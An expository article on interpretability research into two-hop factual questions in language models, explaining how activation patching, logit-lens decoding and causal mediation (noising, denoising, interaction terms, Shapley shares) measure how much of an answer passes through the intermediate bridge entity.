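# Measuring how much of a two-hop answer passes through the intermediate entity: swaps, ablations, path patching and consistency scores

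## Two routes to the same answer, and how researchers intervene on the middle step

The answer to a two-hop question follows from two linked facts. For example, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" can be answered from the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The question names the subject (Dallas) but not the entity that connects it to the answer (Texas), which researchers call the bridge entity, or bridge. Large language models can often answer such questions immediately, without writing the bridge first. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, have looked for the bridge in the models' internal states and have tried to measure how much of the answer passes through it.

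A model could get to Austin in two ways. On the compositional route, it forms an internal representation of Texas from the words "the state containing Dallas" and uses that representation to find the capital. On the direct route, which many papers call a shortcut, it goes from Dallas to Austin without using any representation of Texas, perhaps because it memorized the ending of a very similar sentence in training. Both routes can operate at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this Dallas prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the model uses both routes.

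The mix of routes matters when a fact changes. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and engineers updated only what the model stores about Texas. The compositional route would then lead to Houston while the direct route would still lead to Austin, so the model's answer would depend on how much each route contributes.

Both routes end in Austin, so a correct answer doesn't show how much each contributed. Checking that the model knows each fact separately shows only that it could use the compositional route. A better behavioral test is to delete part of the question. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. It discarded a prompt if the model still produced Yoko Ono from "The spouse of Imagine is" or from "The spouse of the performer is". This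 removes cases in which a crude association is enough by itself, but it can't rule out a weaker association that isn't enough alone and still contributes when the model sees the whole question. Researchers have to look inside the model to detect that contribution.

### Inside the model

These models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Meta's LLaMA 3 has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

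Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process information within a single position. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) adopts the common view that MLP layers hold the factual associations and that attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, carry information between positions. Attention in these models lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", therefore, no position before "Dallas" can hold Texas as the result of working out which state is meant. But by the time the model reaches "Dallas", it has already processed "capital", so the architecture allows it to start computing Austin at that position.

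At the last position the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A consequence is that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

P(Austin) / P(Sacramento) = exp(logit of Austin − logit of Sacramento)

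The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to measure what the vector contains. If "Texas" is among the highest-ranked tokens halfway through the model, the vector there contains some information about Texas.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in a range of two-step tasks, using only examples where the model could do each step. When the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 turned an English word into the Spanish for its opposite, the lens clearly showed the English opposite as an intermediate result. When the model went from a film to the birth year of its director, the lens showed no trace of the director before the correct year appeared. Across tasks, the strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). The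 model can therefore answer correctly with or without a visible intermediate result, though one that the lens fails to show may still be present in another format.

### Where the bridge turns up

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where a vector may encode an entity without yet favoring its name as the next token. Biran and colleagues therefore used a different decoder, Patchscopes, which copies a hidden vector into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the vector represents. The researchers applied it to six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, on questions drawn from a set of 82,020.

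The bridge became decodable early, at the last token of the phrase describing it ("Imagine" in "the performer of Imagine"), in 46% to 75% of correctly answered cases, depending on the model. Information then moved to the final position of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers. To test for this transfer, the researchers blocked attention between the two positions over seven consecutive layers and checked whether the answer changed. Counting two decoding tests as well, they detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases. The answer became decodable at the final position later still. For LLaMA 3 8B, the average layers were about 9 for the bridge, 10 for the transfer and 13 or 14 for the answer, and the largest push toward the output token came well above those layers.

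The sequence also suggested why models sometimes answer both single-hop questions correctly but fail the combined one. The first hop may finish so late that the remaining layers don't contain the facts needed for the second. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Since the best pair of layers can be chosen separately for each question, these figures indicate potential rather than a working repair.

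If a decoder finds John Lennon in 60% of cases, that is the fraction of questions in which it found him. It doesn't measure how much he contributed to any one answer. The paper describes the sequence as one prominent pathway and acknowledges that others most likely exist.

Later work has found the same basic order in two-hop questions, but not always in longer chains. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model trained on two-hop facts and found a handover at layer 5, by which point the bridge was strongly present at the position of the first relation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the order did not reverse in two-hop questions but often did in longer chains. On four-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B, the final answer became decodable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became decodable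 at the subject at layer 5.6.

In their two-hop results for the older model GPT-J, the final answer could be decoded at the subject's position at layer 3.8 on average, slightly before the bridge entity at layer 4.4. A direct route would produce this order, but the readings are unfiltered and come from shallow layers, where Patchscopes output is noisy according to the paper, so they are a hint at most.

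The effect of an intervention on the bridge entity depends on when the rest of the model starts using that entity. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, replaced the vector at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge with the vector the same model produces for the bridge's name in a neutral sentence. In the early-to-middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B), this raised second-hop accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question included the name. The replacement failed in late layers because the model had already begun to use that position.

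### One patch, step by step

Shi's replacement is an example of activation patching, the basic tool of this field, which overwrites an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure step by step in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The steps for the Dallas question are as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the subject: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the same sentence with Oakland. Left alone, the model completes one with Austin and the other with Sacramento.
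2. Run the Oakland prompt and save the residual stream at one place, say at the "Oakland" position after layer 10. This is the donor run.
3. Run the Dallas prompt as far as layer 10, then overwrite the vector at the "Dallas" position with the saved one. This is the recipient run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute on the altered vector, and compare the logits of Austin and Sacramento with those from the two unpatched runs.
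5. Repeat at other layers and positions, or with a smaller target such as the output of a single MLP layer.

What the patch can detect depends on the donor prompt. Setting the vector to zero would erase everything stored there, including whatever marks the sentence as being about geography. A donor prompt with the same wording leaves that information in place and changes only what differs between Dallas and Oakland. Similar prompts also keep the model working with the kind of input it normally receives, which is why *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping them in.

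The result of step 4 usually falls between those of the two unpatched runs, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. There are three possibilities for the word the model produces.

The model may still answer Austin after the patch. This would happen if the direct route dominates, but also if the patch was applied in the wrong place. Information about Texas may have already moved from the "Dallas" position to the final position before layer 10, or the model may hold a second copy somewhere the patch did not change.

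If the model answers Sacramento, the patched vector was strong enough to redirect the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used California to get there. In this prompt, the last token of "the state containing Dallas" is Dallas itself, so the saved vector, which holds California, very likely still holds Oakland too. A model with a direct link from Oakland to Sacramento could therefore give the same answer without using California. The saved vector may even contain Sacramento already.

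Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a version of the experiment that can detect when a patch copies the donor's finished answer. The donor and recipient prompts shared the first step but differed in the second, so applying the recipient's second step to the donor's bridge gave a different answer from the donor's own. For opposites and translations, the patch raised the answer expected if the recipient used the donor's bridge. In an arithmetic task, it mostly raised the donor's own answer. The design still does not separate the subject from the bridge when both are in the same vector, and much of the design work in later methods is aimed at separating them.

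The model may also produce something else, such as "Texas", "San Francisco" or a word that makes no sense there. In that case, the patch has disrupted the computation without supplying an intermediate entity the model can use. This shows that something at the patched location mattered for producing "Austin", but gives little reason to think it was a representation of Texas.

### Decoding, influence and amount

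Three questions are easy to confuse in this literature: whether an observer can decode the bridge entity from the model's internal state, whether changing the bridge changes the answer, and how much of the answer depends on the bridge.

Decoding the intermediate entity from a model's activations does not show that the entity influences the answer. A vector can contain Texas as a by-product of reading about Dallas, even if nothing later in the model uses it. Khandelwal and Pavlick say their logit-lens signals "do not guarantee causal use", so they added patching experiments. In a joint review by several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath make the general point that knowing what a model represents is not enough to explain how it does things, which is why researchers pair decoders with interventions.

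Showing that the bridge influences the answer does not show how much. In an invented example, the unpatched Dallas run gives Austin a logit of 16 and Sacramento a logit of 9. The difference of 7 makes Austin about 1,100 times as probable. A patch that changes only the bridge then brings the logits to 13 and 12. The model still answers Austin, which is now only 2.7 times as probable. A researcher who recorded only the answer would conclude that the bridge had no effect, even though the patch cut Austin's lead from 7 to 1.

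The share of the answer attributed to Texas depends on the standard of comparison. The patch lowers the difference by 6, which is six sevenths of the original difference of 7. But suppose that replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, so that both routes change together, takes the difference from 7 to −7. The same patch accounts for six fourteenths of that change, which is less than half.

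## What a share of the answer can mean

Epidemiologists had to choose a standard of comparison long before interpretability researchers did. If people who stop smoking have fewer heart attacks, partly because their blood pressure falls and partly for other reasons, an epidemiologist may want to know what fraction of the benefit comes from the fall in blood pressure. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the formal version of this question to a 1992 paper by Robins, an epidemiologist, and Sander Greenland.

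Their approach carries over to two-hop questions with little change. The subject replaces the treatment, and the bridge replaces blood pressure. The outcome is the margin, which is the logit of the original answer minus that of the counterfactual answer.

### Four runs

The original subject, a, is Dallas, and the counterfactual subject, a′, is Oakland. M is the model's representation of the bridge. M(a) is its value on the Dallas prompt, which is Texas, and M(a′) is its value on the Oakland prompt, which is California. Y is the margin of Austin over Sacramento. Y(a, M(a′)) is that margin in a run where the bridge comes from the Oakland prompt and everything else comes from the Dallas prompt.

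Two subjects and two bridges make four runs. The margins below are an invented example.

| Everything except the bridge | Bridge is Texas, M(a) | Bridge is California, M(a′) |
|---|---|---|
| From the Dallas prompt, a | 8 | −2 |
| From the Oakland prompt, a′ | 4 | −8 |

The unpatched runs have margins of 8 and −8. The difference between them, 16, is the total effect of changing the subject and letting everything downstream follow. It is a better denominator than the original margin of 8 because a model may favor the word "Austin" whatever the question, which would raise all four margins equally and cancel out in the difference.

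The total effect has three parts:

Pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)) = 4 − (−8) = 12

Pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a′)) = −2 − (−8) = 6

Interaction = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′, M(a′)) = 8 − 4 + 2 − 8 = −2

Adding the three lines cancels both mixed runs, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total effect, Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)), which matches the numbers, since 12 + 6 − 2 = 16.

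Researchers can patch in either direction. Denoising puts the original bridge into the counterfactual run. Here, putting Texas into the Oakland run raises the margin from −8 to 4, and that change of 12 is the pure indirect effect. Noising puts the counterfactual bridge into the original run. Putting California into the Dallas run lowers the margin from 8 to −2, and that change of 10 is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The bridge therefore accounts for 75% of the total effect by denoising and 62.5% by noising. The shares differ because the bridge makes more difference in this model when the rest of the run comes from Oakland than when it comes from Dallas, not because of measurement error.

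The term "natural indirect effect" can mean either quantity. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), defined it with the treatment held at its reference value, which makes it the pure indirect effect, or 12 in the example. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity "pure" and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment present, which is 10. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), a study of this decomposition in language models, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues note the conflicting definitions and adopt VanderWeele's because interpretability researchers mostly use noising.

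Indirect effects are much easier to measure in language models than in patients. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may affect the disease. To find the indirect effect for one patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it. Nobody can learn that amount without giving the drug, so epidemiologists rely on extra assumptions and on averages over many people. A language model can process the Dallas prompt, the Oakland prompt and both mixtures, and nothing carries over between runs, so all four margins can be measured for a single question.

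Deciding what counts as M is harder. The measured direct effect includes the effect of any second copy of Texas that the patch misses, and the effect attributed to the bridge includes that of any trace of Oakland in the donor vector. The three parts add up to the total effect in either case, so their sum is no evidence that the patch isolated the bridge.

Pearl also defined a controlled direct effect, which holds the intermediate variable at a value the researcher chooses. For the Dallas question, a researcher could insert Florida into both runs and measure how much the margins still differ. The result would be the same for every inserted state if the system were linear. In the invented example it is 4 with Texas (8 − 4) and 6 with California (−2 + 8), so the direct route's contribution depends on which bridge is present.

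### Dividing the interaction

The two shares differ because they depend on the order of the changes. Turning the Oakland run, with a margin of −8, into the Dallas run takes two changes. If the bridge changes first, the margin rises by 12 to 4, and changing everything else adds the remaining 4. If everything else changes first, the margin rises by 6 to −2, and changing the bridge adds 10. Both orders account for the full rise of 16, but the bridge contributes 12 in the first and 10 in the second, because the interaction is counted with whichever change comes second.

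Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, going back from Dallas to Oakland while the bridge stays at Texas changes the margin by −4, so the total effect is 12 − (−4) = 16. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in either order.

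One compromise is to average the results from the two orders. The bridge then gets (12 + 10) / 2 = 11 of the 16, or about 69%, and the direct route gets 5. These shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average difference it makes when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the coalition could assemble.

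The Shapley value is attractive because the shares always add up to the total, and two members who make the same difference to every coalition get the same share. With two routes, though, it just gives half of the interaction to each, and no further experiment on the model could show that half is the right amount. One could argue that the whole interaction belongs to the bridge, since the interaction would vanish if the subject left the bridge unchanged, or equally well that it belongs to the direct route, since it would also vanish if the subject changed nothing but the bridge. The figure of 69% is a conventional summary of the four margins and adds no information to them.

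### Logits or probabilities

The shares also depend on the scale of the output. A margin converts into a two-answer probability, which is the probability of Austin divided by the combined probability of Austin and Sacramento:

Two-answer probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

Converted to probabilities, the margins of 8, −2, 4 and −8 become 99.97%, 11.9%, 98.2% and 0.03%. Noising now lowers the probability by 88 percentage points out of a total effect of 99.9, so the bridge's share is about 88%. Denoising raises it by 98 points, for a share of about 98%. On the logit scale, the same runs gave shares of 62.5% and 75%. If we recorded only which answer won, the bridge's share would be 100% by either method.

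The probability scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. Raising the margin from 4 to 8 accounts for a quarter of the total effect in logits but adds less than two percentage points of probability, so most of the direct route's contribution is lost when the effect is measured in probability.

Changing the scale can even create an interaction. In another invented model, the bridge always adds 8 to the margin and the direct route always adds 6. The margin is 10 with both routes, 2 with only the direct route, 4 with only the bridge and −4 with neither. In logits the interaction is zero, and both methods give the bridge a share of 8 of 14, or 57%. The corresponding two-answer probabilities are 99.995%, 88.1%, 98.2% and 1.8%, so noising gives the bridge 12% and denoising gives it 98%. Either route alone is enough to make Austin the likely answer, so the routes look like substitutes in probability,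 although they contribute independently to the logits.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reported a similar dependence in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers restored MLP outputs at different tokens of a subject's name. Restoring them at the last token had 4.33 times the combined effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the difference between two logits.

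They also found that probability can hide a component that works against the correct answer. In one experiment, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.03 before the patch. No patch could lower it by more than that, so the experiment missed a head that earlier work had shown to push toward the wrong answer. The same would happen to a direct route that opposed the bridge in a two-hop question. This is a good reason to prefer logits for studying how the model works. Probabilities describe what a user would see, which matters more for some purposes, but a share measured in probability can't be compared with a share measured in logits.

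### Routes that overlap, depend on each other or conflict

With the first set of margins, the bridge's share on the logit scale was between 62.5% and 75%, and "about two thirds" would be accurate enough for many purposes. A single rough figure works much less well for other patterns of margins. The table gives invented margins for four of them, on the logit scale. "Original" and "counterfactual" are the two unpatched runs.

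| Pattern | Original | Noised bridge | Denoised bridge | Counterfactual | Share by noising | Share by denoising | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent routes | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Either route is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both routes are needed | 8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Direct route opposes the bridge | 5 | −11 | 9 | −7 | 133% | 133% | 133% |

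When the two routes are redundant, either one is enough to produce the answer. Replacing Texas with California in the Dallas run (noising) then changes nothing, because the direct route keeps Austin ahead by the full 8, so the bridge's share is 0%. Putting Texas into the Oakland run (denoising) moves the margin from −8 to 8, so the bridge's share is 100%. The direct route's share is also 0% by noising and 100% by denoising. The pure effects are 16 each, and an interaction of −16 brings their sum back to the total of 16.

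Heimersheim and Nanda call this pattern an OR gate. They describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behavior, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. A redundant bridge is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who used only noising could wrongly conclude that the model never computes Texas or never uses it. Redundancy is a realistic concern here because a model that has seen a lot of text about both Dallas and Texas may well have two good ways to reach Austin.

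**Joint need.** If the model needs both routes, the figures reverse. Taking away the bridge removes the whole effect, while supplying it to the Oakland run has no effect. Both pure effects are zero and the interaction is 16. A model could show this pattern if a later layer retrieved Austin only when its information about the city and the state agreed. The mixed runs would then fail because no ordinary prompt combines Dallas with California, and the experiment would partly measure the model's response to a contradiction.

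Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use clownfish to illustrate an outcome that needs both a cause and the intermediate it produces. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one changes sex and becomes the female. Offspring require both her and a male, so it would make little sense to ask what percentage of them came by way of the female.

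For this reason, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining noising and denoising to find the components behind a behavior. Noising finds all the inputs of an AND gate, where every input is needed, but misses those of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. Using both finds the components but doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. The Shapley value doesn't settle this either, since it gives the bridge 50% whether the two routes are redundant, jointly needed, or equal and independent. Disabling the bridge would change nothing in the first case, remove the whole effect in the second and remove half of it in the third.

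**Opposition.** The last row of the table needs a different question, because for Dallas both routes plausibly favor Austin. Michigan City is in Indiana, so its state capital is Indianapolis, but a direct association with the word "Michigan" would favor Lansing. The counterfactual subject is Detroit, whose state capital is Lansing, and the margin is that of Indianapolis over Lansing. Changing the bridge from Michigan to Indiana adds 16 to the margin. Changing everything else from Detroit to Michigan City subtracts 4, because in this invented model the name "Michigan City" favors Lansing more strongly than "Detroit" does. The total effect is 12, so the bridge's share is 133% and the direct route's is −33%.

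Pearl discusses a similar case, a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots directly while also preventing pregnancies, which themselves make clots more likely. The arithmetic is correct and the individual effects are easy to interpret, but a share over 100% is not a part of a whole. The share also becomes unstable as the opposing effects approach each other in size. If the direct route subtracted 15 instead of 4, the total effect would be 1 and the bridge's share would be 1,600%, even though the bridge's effect had not changed.

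The margin detects opposition only if the direct route favors one of the two answers being compared. If Dallas were directly associated with Houston, the direct route would raise Houston's logit. That could make the model answer the original question wrongly without changing the margin between Austin and Sacramento.

### How large the interaction gets in practice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in language models and found that they range from negligible to very large, so these patterns matter in practice. The decomposition above is their central proposition. They treat one component at a time, usually an attention head, as M, and everything that bypasses it as the rest of the run. They attribute the interaction to the residual stream, which always carries information around the patched component, a structure known in causal theory as a recanting witness.

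A second result limits how large the interaction can be:

|interaction| ≤ (change in M) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature)

Each change is the length of the vector by which the component's output or the bypass moves when the prompt changes. Curvature, the largest second derivative of the margin in any direction, measures how far the rest of the model departs from a straight-line response between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the prompt change leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, or if their effects on the output are additive.

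Transformers are nonlinear in several ways, and normalization is the easiest to picture. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. A large contribution from one route therefore shrinks what the layer receives from the other, even if the two contributions point in unrelated directions.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.919 for a task that involves completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names. When that prompt used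 unrelated names instead, the correlation fell to 0.509. It was 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task about which year follows another. When the correlation is that low, the choice between noising and denoising almost entirely determines which heads appear important.

Looking at individual heads helps explain these correlations. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts from the names task, where the counterfactual prompts use unrelated names.

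| Head in GPT-2 small | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Interaction | Effect by noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) copies the correct name to the output. Measured by denoising, it is the most important of the model's 144 heads, but the interaction removes almost nine tenths of its effect when the rest of the model is processing the original prompt. L8H6 helps steer heads like L9H9 away from the wrong name. It has no effect alone but the largest effect of any head once the others are working. In a real model, then, L9H9 is close to the redundancy pattern and L8H6 is close to the joint-need pattern.

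However, the sign of the interaction is only a clue to the relationship. Four backup heads in the same model had negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the work of the main name-copying heads. If so, they should have mattered more after the researchers disabled the main heads, but for three of the four, the head's effect hardly changed.

The parts of a larger set also interact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the counterfactual prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as the circuit for this task lowered it by 4.75. The other heads helped the model when the circuit was intact and pushed it toward the wrong name when it was not. If a model represents the bridge entity in several layers or positions, a researcher therefore has to patch them all together instead of patching each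 one separately and adding up the shares.

The results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues all concern attention heads in other tasks, not bridge entities, so they show how large an interaction can be but not how large it is for Texas. The bound gives some reason to expect a noticeable interaction there. The Dallas and Oakland prompts are worded very similarly, but changing the subject is meant to change both the bridge and the direct route, and the interaction can grow with the product of those two changes.

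Models built to have a known mechanism may be misleadingly simple. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that the Tracr compiler had produced from written programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was practically zero (below 0.00001). Tracr gives each variable a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a variable and its bypass usually add up. In the other 30 programs, some operation combined the patched variable with something else that the prompt change had altered, for example by comparing two counts. A method that recovers the right shares in models without interactions has not been tested on the main difficulty.

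### One number or several

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction and not try to eliminate it. Ranking heads by the pure indirect effect alone would remove the interaction from the scores, but heads that work only in combination with others, such as L8H6, would then look useless. The study follows Ikram and VanderWeele, who complained that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance when it can reflect a real biological process. In one of their examples, the interaction describes how esophageal cancer develops. Acid reflux damages the esophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer while the reflux continues but heals if the reflux stops.

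The argument is at least as strong for a two-hop question. A large negative interaction is evidence that the model can reach the answer in two ways, and a large positive one is evidence that it needs both. Many readers would find this more useful than a percentage. A researcher who has already run both prompts and patched in one direction needs only one more run to measure the interaction.

There are still reasons to want a single number. A researcher may want to know whether larger models rely more on the bridge, or whether reliance grows during training, and comparing dozens of models by three numbers each is awkward. People also want to reuse a measurement after other parts of the model change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched still contributes 0.5 after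 an earlier head changes. Patching one place at a time generally can't answer that.

They tested it on a connection between two heads in the circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small. After changing the earlier head, they held the later head at its normal value and at a replacement value, and compared the two outputs. The later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. The researchers call the result exploratory, and it concerns only one connection, but it shows that a single number can sometimes stay nearly the same after a change elsewhere in the model, even in a circuit where other interactions are large.

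For any two-hop question, the gap between the shares measured by noising and by denoising is the size of the interaction divided by the size of the total effect. In the first example, the gap is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points. If the gap is small, the choice of convention hardly matters and one number is a fair summary, but if it is large, a fair summary has to give the range.

The check has to come before any averaging over questions. If half of the questions have an interaction of 10 and the other half have −10, the average is zero and the gap disappears. An average share can also be misleading, because a mean of 50% could come from questions in which both routes contribute equally or from a mixture of purely compositional and purely direct answers. In the names task, the pure indirect effect varied so much between prompts that its standard deviation was larger than its mean for 22 of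 the 26 circuit heads.

Which number to use often depends on the purpose of the measurement. Noising most closely matches the case of the engineers who update only what a model stores about Texas, because the subject and the direct route stay the same while the bridge leads to a different answer. Denoising is more useful for finding out whether supplying a missing bridge would correct a failed answer.

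## Swapping the bridge for another entity

To get a run that combines California with everything else from the Dallas prompt, a researcher has to edit the model's internal state. The edit should replace the model's entire representation of Texas and nothing else. These aims conflict in practice, because an edit large enough to replace all of that representation usually also changes some of the model's representation of Dallas.

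### Where to make the swap

A swap at the "Dallas" position can work only in the middle layers. In the first layers, that position does not yet represent Texas, and by the last layers, the information needed for the answer has already been moved to later positions. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, located the layer after which swaps stop working in Gemma-3-4B, an open 34-layer model from Google. They began with a simpler task, naming the capital of a given country. When they replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Japan, the model answered Tokyo for swaps at layer 21 or earlier and Moscow for swaps at later layers.

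*Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured this crossover at both the entity's position and the final position, using prompts that combine one entity with one relation. Patches at the entity's position succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2% to 4% in the late layers. The success rate of patches at the final position rose across the layers from about 2.4% to between 88% and 97%. The effect measured by patching a single position and layer therefore depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

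A decoder can find the bridge entity at a position where the model doesn't use it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. They could decode the state or country at the city's position, from as early as layer 7, and also at the position where the model produces its answer. Swapping it at the city's position could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but the model didn't use it at the answer position. A researcher who edited only the answer position would have wrongly concluded that the bridge didn't matter.

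One way to avoid choosing which positions to edit is to edit them all. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Editing every position makes it less likely that the swap will miss a copy of the bridge, but it doesn't show which copy the model used.

### How much of the vector to replace

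The simplest swap overwrites the whole vector at the "Dallas" position with the vector from the Oakland prompt. In the first layers, this vector encodes little more than the word itself, so swapping it there is practically the same as typing "Oakland", and both routes change together. If the two unpatched runs have margins of 8 and −8, the patched run will have a margin close to −8, and the bridge will appear to account for 100% of the total effect. A model that went straight from Dallas to Austin without representing Texas would give the same result.

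Waiting until the model represents California doesn't fully solve the problem, because the vector may still encode Oakland or already encode Sacramento. Zahedi and colleagues therefore treat the effect of copying the whole vector as an upper bound on what any edit at that position could achieve.

A narrower swap changes only the part of the vector that represents the bridge. To find that part, Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced. For each layer, the J-lens estimates how a small change to the vector affects the model's later output, averaged over many prompts. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction, which is roughly the change that most disposes the model to produce that token at some point. The swap is then:

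h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

Here h is the original vector, h′ is the edited one, and d_old and d_new are the directions for Texas and California, each of length 1. The product h · d_old is the amount of Texas in the vector, and s is the strength of the swap. If the vector holds 3 units of Texas, a swap of strength 1 replaces them with 3 units of California, and a swap of strength 4 replaces them with 12.

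Zahedi and colleagues compared this edit with two others on one-step tasks, using a strength of 2 and the best layer for each task.

| Task | J-lens swap | Random direction, same size | Whole-vector copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The last two rows show that a J-lens swap can fail even when the model uses the word at that position. Copying the vector changed the answer in at least 80% of cases, but the J-lens swap almost never did. Zahedi and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging. A country's name means much the same thing in every context, but "flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, so its average direction fits no particular sense well.

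The J-lens also covers only single tokens, and many bridges have names that span several. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of "black hole", the bridge between a description of an object that traps light and the answer "event horizon". They ask the model to remember a concept, follow the request with an unrelated sentence about Paris, and build the concept's representation from the vectors at that sentence. Swapping these representations shifted answers toward the replacement concept's answers. This method is useful for measuring routes because the prompt that supplies "black hole" contains neither the original subject nor the original question.

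### What else the donor carried

Even a narrow swap can carry more than the bridge, so researchers need other donors for comparison, such as a different city in the same state. If a researcher copies the "Houston" vector into the Dallas run, the bridge is still Texas and the answer is still Austin, so any drop in the margin would come from disturbing something other than the state. If the Oakland donor lowers the margin by 10 and the Houston donor lowers it by 3, replacing Texas can't account for all of the 10.

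Houston may have its own direct link to Austin, just as Oakland may have one to Sacramento, so the comparison using the Houston donor can't measure how much these direct links contributed. Using several Californian donors, such as Oakland, Fresno and San Diego, would help because they share a bridge but differ in how often they appear in text near "Sacramento". If the margin depends on which of them supplies the vector, the swap is moving information about the city as well as the state.

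A donor prompt with a different second step, such as "the largest city of the state containing Oakland", can expose a copied answer. If the swap copied the donor's answer, the Dallas run would output Los Angeles instead of Sacramento. This test still can't separate the influence of California from that of Oakland.

Gurnee and colleagues used averaging to reduce the influence of both the subject and the question. For each bridge, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it. They averaged the model's state over these prompts and subtracted the average over all bridges. They call the result a probe, and any one subject or answer should largely cancel out of it.

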